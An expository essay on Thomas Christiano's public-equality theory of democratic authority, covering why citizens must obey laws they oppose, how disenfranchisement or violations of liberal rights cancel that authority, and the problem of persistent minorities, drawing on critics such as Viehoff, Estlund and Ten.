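# The limits of democratic authority in Thomas Christiano's theory of public equality

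## Why an equal vote can create a duty to obey

Thomas Christiano argues that citizens ought, within limits, to obey democratic laws that they voted against and still think wrong. He set out this theory in *The authority of democracy* (2004), an article in the *Journal of Political Philosophy*, and at greater length in his book *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). The theory rests on public equality, the requirement that a society treat its members as equals in ways they can see. Christiano holds that democracy meets this requirement by giving each person an equal say, and that citizens therefore owe obedience to its decisions.

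Suppose a legislature raises the income tax. One citizen has read the bill, argued against it and voted for candidates who opposed it. She thinks the new rates are unjust, and she may be right. She knows the state will fine her if she doesn't pay, but she asks why not paying would be wrong. Defending the tax as good doesn't answer her question, because she disagrees. She needs a reason to pay that would hold even if the tax were bad.

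### What a duty to obey amounts to

Authority, in this debate, means a right to rule that gives its subjects a duty to obey because the decision was made, whatever its content. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), Daniel Viehoff describes two features of authority, using terms from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. First, an authoritative law gives a content-independent reason. If the legislature enacts a tax, a citizen has reason to pay because the legislature enacted it, and she would have had the same kind of reason if it had enacted a different one. Second, the law gives a pre-emptive reason. An ordinary reason to pay would be weighed with all the others for and against paying, and a strong enough objection to the tax could outweigh it. A pre-emptive reason replaces at least some of those other reasons. The citizen may still believe that the rates are too high, but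 she has to set that belief aside when she decides whether to pay.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry distinguishes three senses in which a state can have authority. In the weakest sense, the state's use of force is morally justified, which implies nothing about what its citizens ought to do. In the second, its laws also give citizens duties to obey, but citizens don't owe those duties to the state. In the strongest, the state has a right to rule, and its citizens owe it their obedience. People who speak of a state's authority often mean one of the weaker senses.

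Christiano wants to show that a democratic assembly has a right to make binding decisions, and not only that people have good reason to follow them. A hiker who follows a mountain guide's instructions will probably get down safely, so she has good reason to follow them. If she ignores them she is foolish, but she does not violate any right of the guide's to command her. Plenty of governments might be worth obeying in the same way, because people act better when they follow the rules than when they improvise.

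Christiano has to connect equal respect to the duty to obey by showing that a citizen owes her tax because everyone had an equal say in it. Viehoff illustrates how an argument can fail to do this by imagining a "Hobbesian democrat", who believes that only democracy treats citizens with equal respect and that people should obey any state able to keep order. Both beliefs could be true even if the equal vote added nothing to the duty to obey.

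### Justice that people can see

Christiano's argument, as Mladenović (2015) reconstructs it in *Public Equality, Democracy and Justice*, begins with an account of persons. Human beings can recognise value, as when they admire a landscape or choose to act morally, and they can create it, as when they make a work of art. Christiano therefore calls them authorities in the realm of value, though he does not mean political authority. This capacity gives every person a dignity that rules out sacrificing some for the benefit of others. A person's well-being lies in exercising the capacity happily, so someone does not fare well merely because others force them to do good. Justice requires treating like cases alike, so if there is no relevant difference between persons, it requires advancing everyone's well-being, or interests, equally.

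The weakest of these premises is that people do not differ in any relevant way. Some people are more talented than others, and one might think that they deserve more. Christiano applies the premise only to people who have not yet reached adulthood, before differences in productive talent become evident. Mladenović doubts that this works and gives the example of a violinist who is rich and famous at five. A more familiar complaint about equality is that it would favour making everyone equally badly off. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) answers with the principle that an unequal distribution is more just than an equal one if everybody has more under it.

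Accepting that a society should advance everyone's interests equally does not settle what tax a citizen owes, and people who accept it will disagree about what it requires. Christiano gives three reasons for this disagreement. People have different talents and surroundings, so different things are good for them. They make mistakes about their own and other people's interests. They are also biased towards their own interests, often without noticing. A farmer who has had two bad harvests and a clerk on a steady salary may both want a fair tax, but each will tend to design it around his own circumstances.

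Anyone who lives among people like this has three fundamental interests, according to Christiano. The first is in correcting the bias of others, since a policy they make without hearing from her will probably reflect their circumstances and overlook hers. The second is in being at home in the world, which means living in surroundings that make sense to her and in which she can carry out her plans. The third is in having others recognise her as an equal. Christiano calls these interests fundamental because a person is unlikely to do well in anything else if they are not met.

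Christiano infers from the facts and the interests that a society that sets out to treat its members as equals must do so publicly, in a way they can detect. A person who cannot tell whether her society treats her as an equal has good reason to suspect that it does not, given what she knows about bias. If one group denies another the means of finding out, it in effect tells them that their interests matter less, which Christiano, as quoted by Mladenović, calls "a disastrous loss of moral standing".

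Christiano's standard of visibility is modest. His condition of weak publicity requires that a person making a reasonable effort could tell whether a principle of justice is being followed. She need not make the effort or share her neighbours' theory of justice. Christiano gives the example of a debtor who repays a debt on the agreed day by paying the money straight into the creditor's bank account without telling him. So many payments pass through the account that day that the creditor cannot see that this one has arrived. When he telephones, the debtor assures him that the debt is settled. If the debtor had handed him the money in person, there would have been no doubt. The creditor gets what he is due either way, and Christiano does not deny that the debtor did justice, but he thinks the bank payment is deficient as a matter of justice because the creditor could not see it done.

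Mladenović argues that people can do justice in their private dealings without publicity, and borrows a case from the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. A woman believes that everyone should give the poor whatever they do not need for themselves. Fearing that this demand would put people off, she publicly recommends giving ten per cent, while she gives far more and urges friends who share her views to do the same. She advances equality by not being open about what it requires. The example is open to dispute, but Christiano conceded the point. He replied that friends and family know a good deal about one another's interests and can live by less impersonal norms, whereas public equality is meant for strangers.

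The debtor example still works despite that concession if the debtor and creditor are strangers, as nearly all citizens of a large country are to one another. Institutions provide a stronger case. Mladenović describes a court that tries a man in secret, in his absence, for an offence he committed but cannot remember. The verdict is correct, but the man cannot know this because he has no access to the evidence.

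### Why the stakes have to be equal

Christiano argues that a particular group of people should decide things together because they share a common world, a society in which nearly all the fundamental interests of each member are bound up with those of every other. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano 2011) explains that modern states tend to produce such worlds because so much in each person's life depends on one system of legislation, courts, schools and public goods. The members need not share a culture or nationality. Their interests may depend on one another simply because what some do affects the rest.

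The common world matters because it gives people roughly equal stakes. Where stakes are very unequal, an equal vote can be unfair. If a street voted on whether one family should sell its house, the family could reasonably object that its neighbours had far too much say. By contrast, a country's tax code helps to determine what everyone can own, which schools their children attend and how they will live when they are old, and nobody can opt out of it. Christiano concludes that equal votes suit a common world. He adds that a common world is the clearest case of equal stakes but only a sufficient condition, so other arrangements might also qualify.

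This is the least clearly defined part of the theory. In *The Constitution of Equality* Christiano refers to "roughly equal stakes", and in his reply to critics he guesses that in many political societies 80 to 90 per cent of the population meets the definition. Cindy Holder, in *Democratic Authority from the Outside Looking In* (2011), objects that he ties the common world too closely to the state and seems to give connections through the state priority over those created by other institutions. David Lefkowitz, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, asks why stakes must be equal. Someone might have a claim to take part in other people's decisions if they deeply shape her prospects, even if most of her interests lie elsewhere. Many people outside the United States suffer from the biases of American citizens and officials, and Lefkowitz suspects that Christiano's premises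 lead to a democratic world state.

Christiano accepts much of this. He agrees that the boundaries of a common world are fuzzy, and he calls his principle of justice "ultimately a cosmopolitan principle". For now, he thinks foreigners should exercise their influence through fair negotiation between states. The dispute affects who should count among the voters, which is a serious question for some purposes, but it does little to weaken the taxpayer's duty to obey, because the taxpayer is clearly one of them.

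### From an equal say to a duty to pay

People who share a common world need common rules. Abstract principles of justice often leave open what people owe each other. Even where they do not, people still have to coordinate, and they treat one another as equals partly by living under the same law. In Christiano's view, the state settles for practical purposes what justice consists in, and the case for democracy depends on the state being needed for this.

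Citizens cannot tell from reading a tax law whether it treats them as equals, because they disagree about what equal treatment in taxation would be. But they can check how the legislature passed it. According to Estlund (2009), in *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality*, the theory's central move is that the procedure has to display equal regard for everyone's interests because the decisions themselves cannot. If each person has an equal vote and an equal chance to speak, each can press her own interests, correct others' mistakes about them and see that society gives her judgment the same weight as anyone else's. Christiano adds an equal right to stand for office and, more controversially, equal resources for bargaining. He does not require citizens to vote on every law. Representatives hold more power than other people, but he thinks a representative system gives even the least powerful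 citizen more control than she would have under direct democracy, which has no division of labour.

Arrangements other than an equal vote might also show publicly that everyone's interests matter equally. Richard Arneson, a political philosopher who values democracy for its results, has suggested that an autocracy that reliably produced just policies would show its commitment to justice better than any voting procedure could. Estlund raises the harder case of giving extra votes to people with a college education. He argues that if the evident purpose were to find out which laws serve everybody equally, the scheme would express a view about who judges well without disrespecting anyone's interests.

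Christiano replies to both that the standards for picking out the competent are partisan. Since everyone knows that people misread interests unlike their own, those given less power would have very good reason to think that the scheme gave their interests less weight. This narrows the gap Estlund relies on, since a graduate of perfect goodwill may still have a poor idea of what a farm labourer needs. But it may not close it, because a citizen could think the graduates mistaken without thinking them biased against her. Christiano's case is strongest where opinions about policy divide by class, occupation or education, as they often do.

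The argument so far shows only that a society ought to make its laws by equal vote. The duty to obey arises because disobedience undermines the equality of that vote. Suppose the taxpayer keeps her money because she thinks the tax unjust. How to share the cost of common institutions was for all citizens to decide, and her opinion already counted equally in that decision. By refusing to pay, she makes her opinion count a second time, without regard to anyone else's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Christiano's view, people who withhold taxes on such grounds claim a right superior to that of others to determine how the society arranges its shared affairs. In doing so, they treat their fellow citizens as inferiors.

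Both marks of authority follow from this. Refusing to pay would be the same wrong whichever tax the assembly had chosen, so her reason to pay is independent of the law's content. The vote was meant to settle objections like hers, so they cannot be grounds for not paying. She can still believe the law is unjust, say so, and campaign for its repeal. Christiano gives this duty priority over her own conception of economic justice because fellow citizens can reasonably dispute that conception, while all of them can see whether each had an equal say.

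Viehoff thinks that this kind of argument misdescribes what a person does when she acts on her own judgment. When someone refuses to pay a tax she considers unjust, her reason is the tax's injustice, not her belief that it is unjust, and if she has misjudged the tax she has no such reason. So she does not give her own opinion a status that she denies to other people's. Viehoff makes this point against a simpler argument from fairness. He rejects Christiano's appeal to public respect separately, on the ground that it shows that democratic institutions are valuable but not that anyone must obey their decisions.

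The point about reasons seems right, and it counts against any version of the argument that accuses the refuser of treating her own opinion as law. But Christiano can reply that her neighbours have no way to check whether her judgment is just. They do know that people's judgments tend to favour their own interests, and that she keeps the money she would have paid in tax. They can also see that a matter that concerns everyone has gone her way because she decided it should. Whether this is enough to give her a duty to pay, and not merely to give her neighbours a reason to resent her, depends on how much weight one gives to visible equality. A reader who cares only whether the tax is just will side with Viehoff.

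### Raz and consent

Raz, by contrast, argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying the first than by deciding for herself. Christiano objects that citizens disagree about what those reasons are, and so about whether the legislature helps anyone act on them. "We have to ask, who gets to make the decision?" he writes in a passage that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes. A wise autocrat could pass Raz's test, since his subjects might act better by obeying him. But they would have had no say in the rules that shape their lives, so under Christiano's theory he would lack the right to rule that a democratic assembly has.

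Consent theory holds that people must obey because they have agreed to. John Locke argued that whoever consents to form a political society thereby consents to majority rule. He also thought that the majority could then choose a king, so consent has no special tie to an equal vote. Christiano's argument does not rely on consent. The taxpayer shares a common world with her fellow citizens whether or not she agreed to, and she already has a duty to treat them as equals. If she could escape the tax by withholding consent, she would again be settling by herself a question that all of them should decide together.

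## Christiano's argument that some democratic decisions have no authority

Christiano holds that a law taking the vote away from the members of a small religious sect would have no authority, even if the legislature that raised the income tax passed it with the same majority and after an equally open debate. His argument for paying the tax was that everyone had an equal say in it. The members of the sect would have had an equal say in this law too, since they voted in the last election and their representatives spoke against the bill. Christiano derives the law's lack of authority from public equality, the same principle that gave the tax its authority.

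An internal limit on democratic authority, like this one, follows from the principles that justify democracy, while an external limit comes from some independent value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a democratic decision to fight an unjust war. A citizen has reason to go along with the decision, because doing so treats her fellow citizens as equals, and reason to refuse, because the war wrongs people abroad. The wrong may be serious enough to outweigh her reason to obey, but it doesn't remove that reason. Philosophers call a consideration that weighs against another in this way countervailing.

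Christiano thinks that internal limits undercut a democratic decision's authority, which means they remove the reason to obey it and leave nothing to weigh against other reasons. A bus passenger with a valid ticket has a claim to her seat, though she may have to give it up to someone who is ill. If her ticket expired yesterday, she has no claim to the seat.

### The argument step by step

In his 2004 article, Christiano begins with disenfranchisement. He claims that an assembly embodies public equality only while its decisions do not publicly violate it, and he then extends the argument to other wrongs. He takes the same route in chapter 7 of *The Constitution of Equality*. Coletti (2023), in *On Judicial Review and Democratic Authority*, a master's thesis, reconstructs the chapter's argument about the vote roughly as follows:

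1. A democratic assembly has authority only if its way of deciding publicly realises justice, or if it is instrumentally just, meaning that it brings about just results.
2. Taking the vote from part of the sane adult population publicly violates equality.
3. An assembly's way of deciding publicly realises justice only when its decisions do not publicly violate justice.
4. So an assembly that votes to disenfranchise part of the population does not publicly realise justice, and it is not instrumentally just either.
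5. So it has no authority when it does this.

The mention of results in the first step matters because someone might argue that the law against the sect has good results. Perhaps the sect's members vote as their preacher tells them, and the majority believes that everyone, including the sect, will get better laws if they don't vote. Christiano can answer this as he answered the proposal to give graduates extra votes: the sect has no reason to trust the majority's opinion that it would do better without a say.

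Christiano can extend his argument about disenfranchisement to other wrongs. An assembly also publicly violates equality if it enslaves some people, radically discriminates against them or suspends their core liberal rights, and the rest of the argument then applies as before. The core liberal rights are the central part of the freedoms of conscience, association, expression and private pursuits. Because the limit covers only this central part, a legislature can still regulate these freedoms in many ways. For example, it can limit the noise at a street meeting without coming close to suspending freedom of association.

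Coletti finds two lines of thought in the chapter about why citizens need not obey such laws. One is that an assembly has a right to rule only if citizens have a duty to obey it, and citizens never have a duty to violate public equality, so the assembly cannot have a right to make laws that violate it. For example, a registrar who follows the new law and strikes the sect's members off the electoral roll takes part in treating them as inferiors. But a critic could reply that the registrar also has a duty to obey the assembly, and that this duty might be stronger than his duty to respect public equality. Coletti therefore thinks that this argument supplies only a countervailing consideration against obeying.

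According to the other argument, the registrar has no duty of obedience to weigh against his duty to the sect. His duty to obey came from public equality, and an assembly that publicly treats part of the population as inferiors no longer embodies public equality, at least in that decision. This argument gives Christiano the strong conclusion he wants, and it depends entirely on the third step.

### Whether a decision can spoil the vote that produced it

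The third step looks at first like a mistake, because whether a vote was equal seems to depend on who could speak and how the votes were counted, not on what people decided. Suppose three sisters inherit a house and agree to settle everything about it by majority vote. Two of them then vote to deny the third a vote in all future decisions. When they later decide to sell the house, she can fairly say that the sale doesn't bind her, because she had no say in it. It is harder to explain why the earlier decision didn't bind her, since she had a vote then and it counted for as much as anyone else's.

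Christiano's explanation rests on what an equal vote expresses. In his reply to critics, he says that making decisions democratically expresses the equality of all the members of a society, and that democracy cannot realise public equality without doing so. A decision that clearly undermines public equality keeps the vote from expressing equality. The third sister could not take her vote as a sign that the others regarded her as an equal, because they treated her equal standing as a matter for the majority to decide. The members of the sect cannot take their vote as such a sign either, because the new law shows that they had it only for as long as the majority saw fit.

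This argument is persuasive in cases of outright exclusion. The majority wants the sect to obey the law out of respect for everyone's equal say, but that law denies the sect an equal say. The majority is permanently putting its judgment above the sect's, which is how the taxpayer who kept her money wronged her neighbours.

The premise is more plausible as the claim that, in making this particular law, the majority did not treat equality as binding on itself. The law does not show that the majority has given up on equality altogether, since people who take the vote from one sect may still respect everyone else's vote, respect the sect's property and give its members fair trials. The narrower claim is enough for Christiano's argument, because he thinks that normally only the offending law loses its authority.

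However, Christiano needs the appeal to what decisions express. If authority depended only on how people voted, a law that forbade the sect's members to worship but let them keep their votes would bind them just as a tax law would.

### Why liberal rights and votes rest on the same interests

Christiano has to connect liberal rights with public equality to show that a ban on worship exceeds the assembly's authority. He distinguishes between disagreements about law and policy and disagreements about how to live. Citizens have to share a tax code, for example, but each can largely decide for herself which religion to follow. In his view, citizens publicly treat one another as equals by settling the first kind of disagreement through equal votes and the second within a framework of liberal rights.

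Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, explains how the interests that supported the equal vote also apply to freedom of conscience. Because of bias, a group that imposes its beliefs on others will probably put its own interests ahead of theirs. People who must accept officially approved beliefs cannot make a world that they understand and feel at home in. They also have an interest in learning the truth, which they pursue by forming opinions, hearing how others respond and reconsidering. And they cannot see that society recognises them as equals if it lets the majority follow its own judgment about religion but forbids them to follow theirs.

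Liberal rights set back some of other people's interests. Some citizens would like to live in a country where everyone shares their faith, and the sect's freedom to worship prevents this. According to Ten, Christiano replies in part that liberal rights make up for much of this loss. Freedom of association lets like-minded people form their own communities and lets anyone leave a group she finds oppressive.

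Christiano deals with the rest of the burden by comparing people in pairs. One sect member's interest in following her conscience outweighs any one neighbour's interest in not having the sect nearby. He does not allow the neighbours to add their interests together, so it makes no difference whether there are ten of them or ten million. A majority vote is a fair way to choose a tax that everyone has to live under, but it cannot settle this matter because it would allow many small interests to override a fundamental one.

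The two sets of rights are also linked in practice. Ten points out that an elected government could control how people form their beliefs between elections and then hold free elections with little risk of losing. But Christiano does not protect liberal rights only to keep elections honest, and his argument covers a prayer meeting with no political purpose as well as a party rally.

Christiano's extension of the argument to liberal rights is even more open to challenge than the argument about votes. If the sect loses its freedom to worship but keeps its votes, its members can campaign for repeal. The taxpayer could also campaign for repeal, and Christiano says she must obey in the meantime.

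Christiano answers that the two laws differ in how far people can reasonably disagree about them. In his 2015 replies, he says that democracy has intrinsic value because, for many decisions, there is no public standard by which to judge the outcome. The tax was a decision of this kind, so an equal say had to suffice. Core democratic, liberal and economic rights, by contrast, are public standards. Anyone can see that a ban on one sect's worship does not treat the sect's members as equals. The argument therefore works only if some questions about equality can be settled without an equal vote, and people disagree about which rights can be settled this way.

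### Good-faith mistakes

In the reply to critics, Christiano says that an assembly defeats democracy's expressive character when it "knowingly" violates the core of democratic or liberal rights. The word "knowingly" raises a difficulty when legislators violate these rights by oversight. Suppose the legislature tries to prevent electoral fraud by requiring every voter to register a permanent address, and nobody notices that this will exclude several thousand people who live on canal boats. The boat dwellers have lost their votes as completely as the sect did, but the legislators forgot about them and did not set out to treat them as inferiors.

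If authority depends on what the majority's decision expresses, this mistake seems to leave the law's authority intact, at least until somebody points it out. A legislature that hears the complaint and does nothing is then acting knowingly. If authority depends on whether each citizen can see that she has an equal say, the registration law lacks authority as soon as it takes effect, because the boat people can see that they have no say. It would not console them that the exclusion was unintended, since they needed the vote partly because other people overlook interests unlike their own.

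The standard of reasonable effort in Christiano's condition of weak publicity suggests a position between these two answers. Legislators who made such an effort would have found out about the boats. On this reading, a law passed in ignorance keeps its authority only if the legislators could not easily have learned the facts. This reading fits the rest of the theory better than a test of what each legislator was thinking at the time, which citizens could rarely check.

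To violate equality "knowingly", a majority must know, or be able to find out, whom it is excluding and from what, but it need not recognise the exclusion as a violation of equality. Legislators who denied women the vote knew whom they were excluding, though some sincerely believed that husbands and fathers looked after women's interests well enough. If such sincerity preserved authority, a majority could keep its authority by being complacent about the people it excluded. Christiano's account of bias rules this out, since he expects people to be sincerely wrong about how well they serve others.

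### A restriction that applies to everybody

A law that restricts a core right for everyone raises a different problem. Suppose a legislature bans all public meetings. Members of the majority lose the same freedom as everyone else, so it is not obvious who has become an inferior.

Often the equality is superficial. A ban on meetings does very little harm to people whose opinions already prevail, but a great deal to people who still have to persuade others. David Lefkowitz explains in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that denials of freedom of conscience almost always involve one party imposing its biased views on others. When that happens, a law's general wording does not make it treat people equally, because the dissenters can see that other people have decided how they are to live.

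The words "almost always" allow for exceptions. Suppose that after a series of bombings a legislature allows the police to open anyone's letters. Christiano counts privacy among the liberal rights, but this law may burden everyone roughly equally. He can still appeal to Paretian egalitarianism, his principle against making everyone equally badly off. Under that principle, the law is unjust if everyone would be better off with private letters, even though it treats them all the same.

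But this shows only that the law is unjust, and Christiano accepts that an unjust law can have authority. To show that this law has none, he would have to show that its injustice is clear. Supporters will say that the law leaves people better off on balance because they are safer, and opponents will say that the police are no more likely to catch the bombers. This looks very much like the kind of disagreement citizens are supposed to settle by voting. Christiano could reply that privacy protects interests too important to trade for a little more safety, and that may be right for a sufficiently sweeping law. But this reply depends on weighing the interests correctly, whereas people can see the inequality in the case of the sect without weighing anything.

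### Clear violations and large ones

Christiano says that major injustices leave democratic authority intact if they do not amount to public inequality, while relatively small violations of public equality can defeat it if they are very clear. He thus separates how serious a wrong is from how obvious it is. Discussions of the limits of democratic authority often focus on how bad a law is. Coletti, for instance, suggests that courts might step in only for "egregious violations of rights", where "egregious" suggests that a wrong is both obvious and serious.

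Ten offers an example of a major injustice that might leave authority intact. A legislature accepts popular myths about what criminals deserve and how well long sentences work, and so imposes systematically excessive punishments. Thousands of people may lose years of their lives. But citizens who study the subject still disagree about how much punishment is just, so they cannot all see that the law treats prisoners as inferiors. If the same legislature barred one innocent citizen from voting in one or two elections, the harm would be tiny by comparison, but anyone could see the inequality, and Christiano thinks this decision would have no authority.

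Christiano's reasons for thinking that anyone has to obey help explain this ordering, which would seem perverse if authority were a reward for just government. Nearly everyone who opposes a law thinks it unjust, and many think it gravely unjust. If grave injustice were enough to cancel the duty to obey, the taxpayer could decide for herself whether her tax was unjust enough, which would again put her own judgment above her neighbours'. She does not do this when she refuses to help exclude the sect, because she is not relying on a theory of justice that her neighbours can reasonably reject.

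The need for clarity also keeps the list of limits short. Christiano says that the principles of public equality cannot extend much beyond democratic rights, liberal rights and an economic minimum without becoming too controversial. Public equality covers only a small proportion of questions about justice, and the assembly can answer the others badly without losing its authority.

Ten is not satisfied and asks why severe injustices to vulnerable groups, such as prisoners or migrants desperate to stay in a country, should not undercut the assembly's authority. Part of the answer is that a law can keep its authority even when people ought to disobey it, because authority also has external limits, where other considerations outweigh the duty to obey. A prison official, for example, might decide that the cruelty of a sentence outweighed his duty to carry it out. Christiano claims that the official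 would still have a duty, even if it were outweighed, whereas the registrar has no such duty.

The emphasis on clarity also seems to favour subtle oppressors over crude ones. A majority that wants fewer votes from the sect could forbid its members to vote, or it could close the polling stations near their homes, shorten voting hours and change the rules about identity papers, with a plausible excuse for each change. The effect might be much the same. Christiano can partly answer this objection, because he asks what a reasonable effort would reveal, and a government that hides the evidence is already denying people the means of seeing how it treats them. But if the excuses are good enough, reasonable people will disagree about whether the changes amount to exclusion or only save money. The laws would then keep an authority they do not deserve. Someone who accepts Christiano's theory has to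 think this better than letting each citizen disobey any law she suspects of being covertly unequal.

### What citizens still owe

An assembly that passes a law violating public equality normally loses authority only over that law. Brettschneider (2011), in *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority*, quotes Christiano's statement in his book that citizens "will still have duties to obey other pieces of legislation that are legitimate". The taxpayer must therefore keep paying even though the legislature has wronged the sect, because her duty to pay comes from the equal vote on the tax.

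People may also have practical reasons to comply with the offending law. Ten notes that widespread disobedience can make a whole legal system less effective, and Brettschneider mentions stability and respect for the legislature as a whole. A member of the sect who has lost her freedom to worship might stay at home because she fears that a confrontation would lead to a riot. She would be complying because of the likely consequences, not because she owed compliance to the assembly, and her reason to comply would end if the danger passed.

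Practical reasons are less likely to justify the registrar's compliance, because he would be taking something away from other people, whereas the worshipper who stays at home gives up something of her own. Striking the sect's members off the roll might keep order, but public equality forbids it.

Christiano's readers describe this loss of authority differently. Lefkowitz writes that laws outside the permitted range have less authority or perhaps none, but adds in a note that Christiano's account is more nuanced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reasons for obeying cease to exist or at least become much weaker. Christiano is firmer in his reply to critics, where he writes that a violation of the principles behind democracy "annuls any obligation or duty to obey the decision".

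It is less clear whether everyone loses the duty to the same extent. Ten cites a passage in the book where Christiano says people without secure liberal or democratic rights do not have to recognise as extensive a right to rule in the assembly as others must. This suggests that the sect might owe less obedience than its neighbours. Ten objects that the assembly acts in the name of all citizens, so a clear injustice to some of them should concern them all. He seems to be right about the offending law itself. If the law does not embody public equality, the registrar has no more duty to enforce it than the sect has to accept it, whatever his own religion.

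The passage makes better sense as a claim about other laws, as disenfranchisement shows. Members of a sect whose worship is banned can still vote on everything else, but if the majority takes away their votes, they have no say in any later election. A legislature elected two years later may pass an ordinary parking law, and every citizen except the sect's members will have had an equal say in it. Their duty to obey the assembly should therefore shrink with each election from which the majority excludes them, even if no later law violates anyone's rights.

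Legislatures can also violate public equality by failing to act. Coletti cites failures to provide adequate electoral materials and to give some neighbourhoods adequate police protection. If the police never answer calls from the sect's part of town, the statutes on assault may be sound, and striking them down would make matters worse. The idea that authority disappears one law at a time does not fit these cases, because no particular law need be at fault. The sect can dispute the assembly's general claim to treat the sect's members as equals, and Christiano has to say that failures of this kind weaken the assembly's authority more broadly.

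### When authority fails altogether

In his reply to critics, Christiano says that only "the most severe, widespread and unavoidable violations" of these rights would defeat the authority of democracy as a whole. Severity and extent matter little for a single law, because one clear violation shows that the decision did not treat people as equals. They matter for democracy as a whole because it takes a great many violations to show that the assembly's decisions generally fail to treat people as equals.

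"Unavoidable" adds a further condition. A legislature that passes a law persecuting a sect may lose the next election, or protests may force it to repeal the law. As long as citizens can bring about such changes, they do not have to choose between the assembly and the rights it violates. Coletti reports that Christiano also considers cases where the authority has completely broken down because it systematically violates public equality. Citizens may then try to establish justice in some other way.

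Even then, nobody else automatically acquires a right to rule. Christiano says that persistent violations would be a reason to prefer non-democratic institutions only if there were good reason to think those institutions would violate public equality much less. He doubts that there often is. If a majority might violate the rights of a minority, he does not think giving power to an even smaller minority is a reliable remedy. He cites statistical studies, including one by Christian Davenport and David Armstrong covering 1976 to 1996, as part of growing evidence that democracies with high participation and real competition protect basic rights significantly better than authoritarian states and weaker democracies.

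Ten is readier than Christiano to imagine exceptions. He observes that a country can have elections or liberal rights without the other, as some writers claim has happened in illiberal democracies and liberal autocracies. He thinks that if every available democratic procedure in a country kept producing very unjust outcomes, there would be good reason to wait for better conditions before setting up a democratic assembly, whether or not the injustices violated public equality. Christiano accepts that democracy might not be justified in a particular country, but only if it led to a great deal of severe injustice and a non-democratic government would be much better at avoiding it. An autocrat who promised to protect the sect would have to show that he was likely to keep his promise, and the sect would have no votes to hold him to it.

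## Persistent minorities and the economic minimum

A majority took away the sect's votes by law. A group can also do badly in a democracy that respects all its rights, because it loses every vote. Christiano calls a sizeable group that always or almost always loses a persistent minority, and holds that its existence undercuts a democratic assembly's authority. He makes a similar claim about an assembly that leaves some citizens without an economic minimum, the basic resources a person needs to exercise liberal and democratic rights. Either problem may arise without any single law exceeding the assembly's authority.

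Some persistent minorities are also victims of tyranny, because the majority violates their civil, political or economic rights. Ten thinks the more interesting case is what Christiano calls the "pure problem" of persistent minorities. In this case, the majority considers carefully what justice requires but decides by its own ideas of justice, which the minority does not share.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that life as a persistent minority can be highly oppressive even if the majority does not try to oppress anyone, because the two sides never agree on what good treatment would be. For example, suppose an island has a hundred voters, of whom sixty farm in the south and forty fish in the north and speak their own language. The farmers want the fishing families to do well. They build a school in the north that teaches in the farmers' language, so the children can find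 work anywhere on the island. They also divide the northern shore into private plots, because in their experience people look after land they own. But the fishing families wanted lessons in their own language and a shore they could all use.

### Ten votes, each sixty to forty

Suppose the island votes on ten issues and each vote goes 60 to 40. If the farmers always vote one way and the fishing families the other, sixty people win ten times and forty people never win. But if the majority changes from issue to issue, everyone can win six times. For example, the voters could form ten groups of ten, with groups one to six winning the first vote, groups two to seven the second, and so on, returning to group one after group ten.

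The average is six wins per person in both cases, and every vote counts equally. A standard measure of voting power, which Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf developed, is the chance that a voter would cast the deciding vote if everyone else voted independently and at random. On the island that chance is about 8 per cent for every voter, whether she farms or fishes.

In a well-known argument for majority rule, summarised in the encyclopedia entry, the political scientist Douglas Rae argued that people get what they want more often under majority rule if each of them is equally likely to favour either side of any question. A newcomer who did not yet know whether she would farm or fish could reason this way and expect to win six votes in ten, but the fishing families can expect to win none because they already know which side they will be on.

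A small group can avoid becoming a persistent minority when other groups sometimes need its support. According to the encyclopedia entry, African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965, though they remained a minority of voters. Ten explains that such support depends on cross-cutting interests, which let people who lose on one issue join a different majority on the next. If some of the farmers also fished, or shared the northerners' religion, the blocs would sometimes break up. Blocs are most likely to last where religious, ethnic and economic interests all divide people along the same line.

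The fishing families are a persistent minority, and Christiano argues in his reply to critics that such a group "in effect lacks the means for affecting law and policy". The three interests that supported an equal say then suffer much as they would if the group had no vote. The fishing families cannot correct the farmers' bias, because the farmers can pass any law without their support and have little reason to listen. They live under rules that make sense to farmers. After enough votes, they can also see that their opinions never make any difference, which gives them reason to doubt that others regard them as equals.

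One might object that an individual farmer has no more effect on the law than a member of a fishing family. Each has one vote, and when the vote is 60 to 40, the result would be the same if any one person had stayed at home. Ten makes the related point that members of a persistent minority take part in democratic procedures, and exercise liberal rights, on equal terms with any other individual.

Arash Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), argues that this way of thinking rests on a mistaken view of power. In his view, people who equate democracy with majority rule fail to account for the power of numbers, so they cannot explain the inequality that members of persistent minorities face. A farmer's vote achieves nothing by itself, but she can count on fifty-nine others to vote with her. The fishing families, who have only one another's support, are always too few to win.

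A critic could say that the farmer is lucky to agree with the majority, and that this luck gives her no power. This may not matter much for Christiano's purposes, because the farmer has less need to influence her neighbours, who live as she does and whose biases tend to favour her interests too. Members of a persistent minority have the greatest need to correct the majority's bias, but they cannot do so.

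Christiano limits the problem to groups of significant size. This restriction makes more sense as a practical one than as a matter of principle, because no institutions could guarantee influence to every individual, and a pattern of defeat is much easier to see in a group. A person with unusual political views will also usually share her neighbours' interest in decent roads and hospitals, so she will often be on the winning side without noticing. But if she lost on everything, she would have the same three interests and the same complaint as the fishing families, and it is hard to see why her complaint should count for nothing because she was alone.

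### Whether the minority is owed influence or good results

According to Ten, Christiano acknowledges in *The Constitution of Equality* that the democratic process, liberal rights and an economic minimum are not enough to sustain democratic authority where there is a persistent minority. He adds a minimum outcome standard, under which a society treats a group unjustly if it does not satisfy the group's interests above some threshold. Meeting the standard is necessary but not sufficient for public equality. A dictator might keep every group above the threshold and still violate public equality, because people would have no say in how he treated their interests beyond that point.

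In his reply to critics, Christiano states the requirement differently, saying that every significant group must have "some minimum of input" if the assembly is to keep its authority. This seems to concern how the island makes its laws, whereas the minimum outcome standard concerns how people fare under them.

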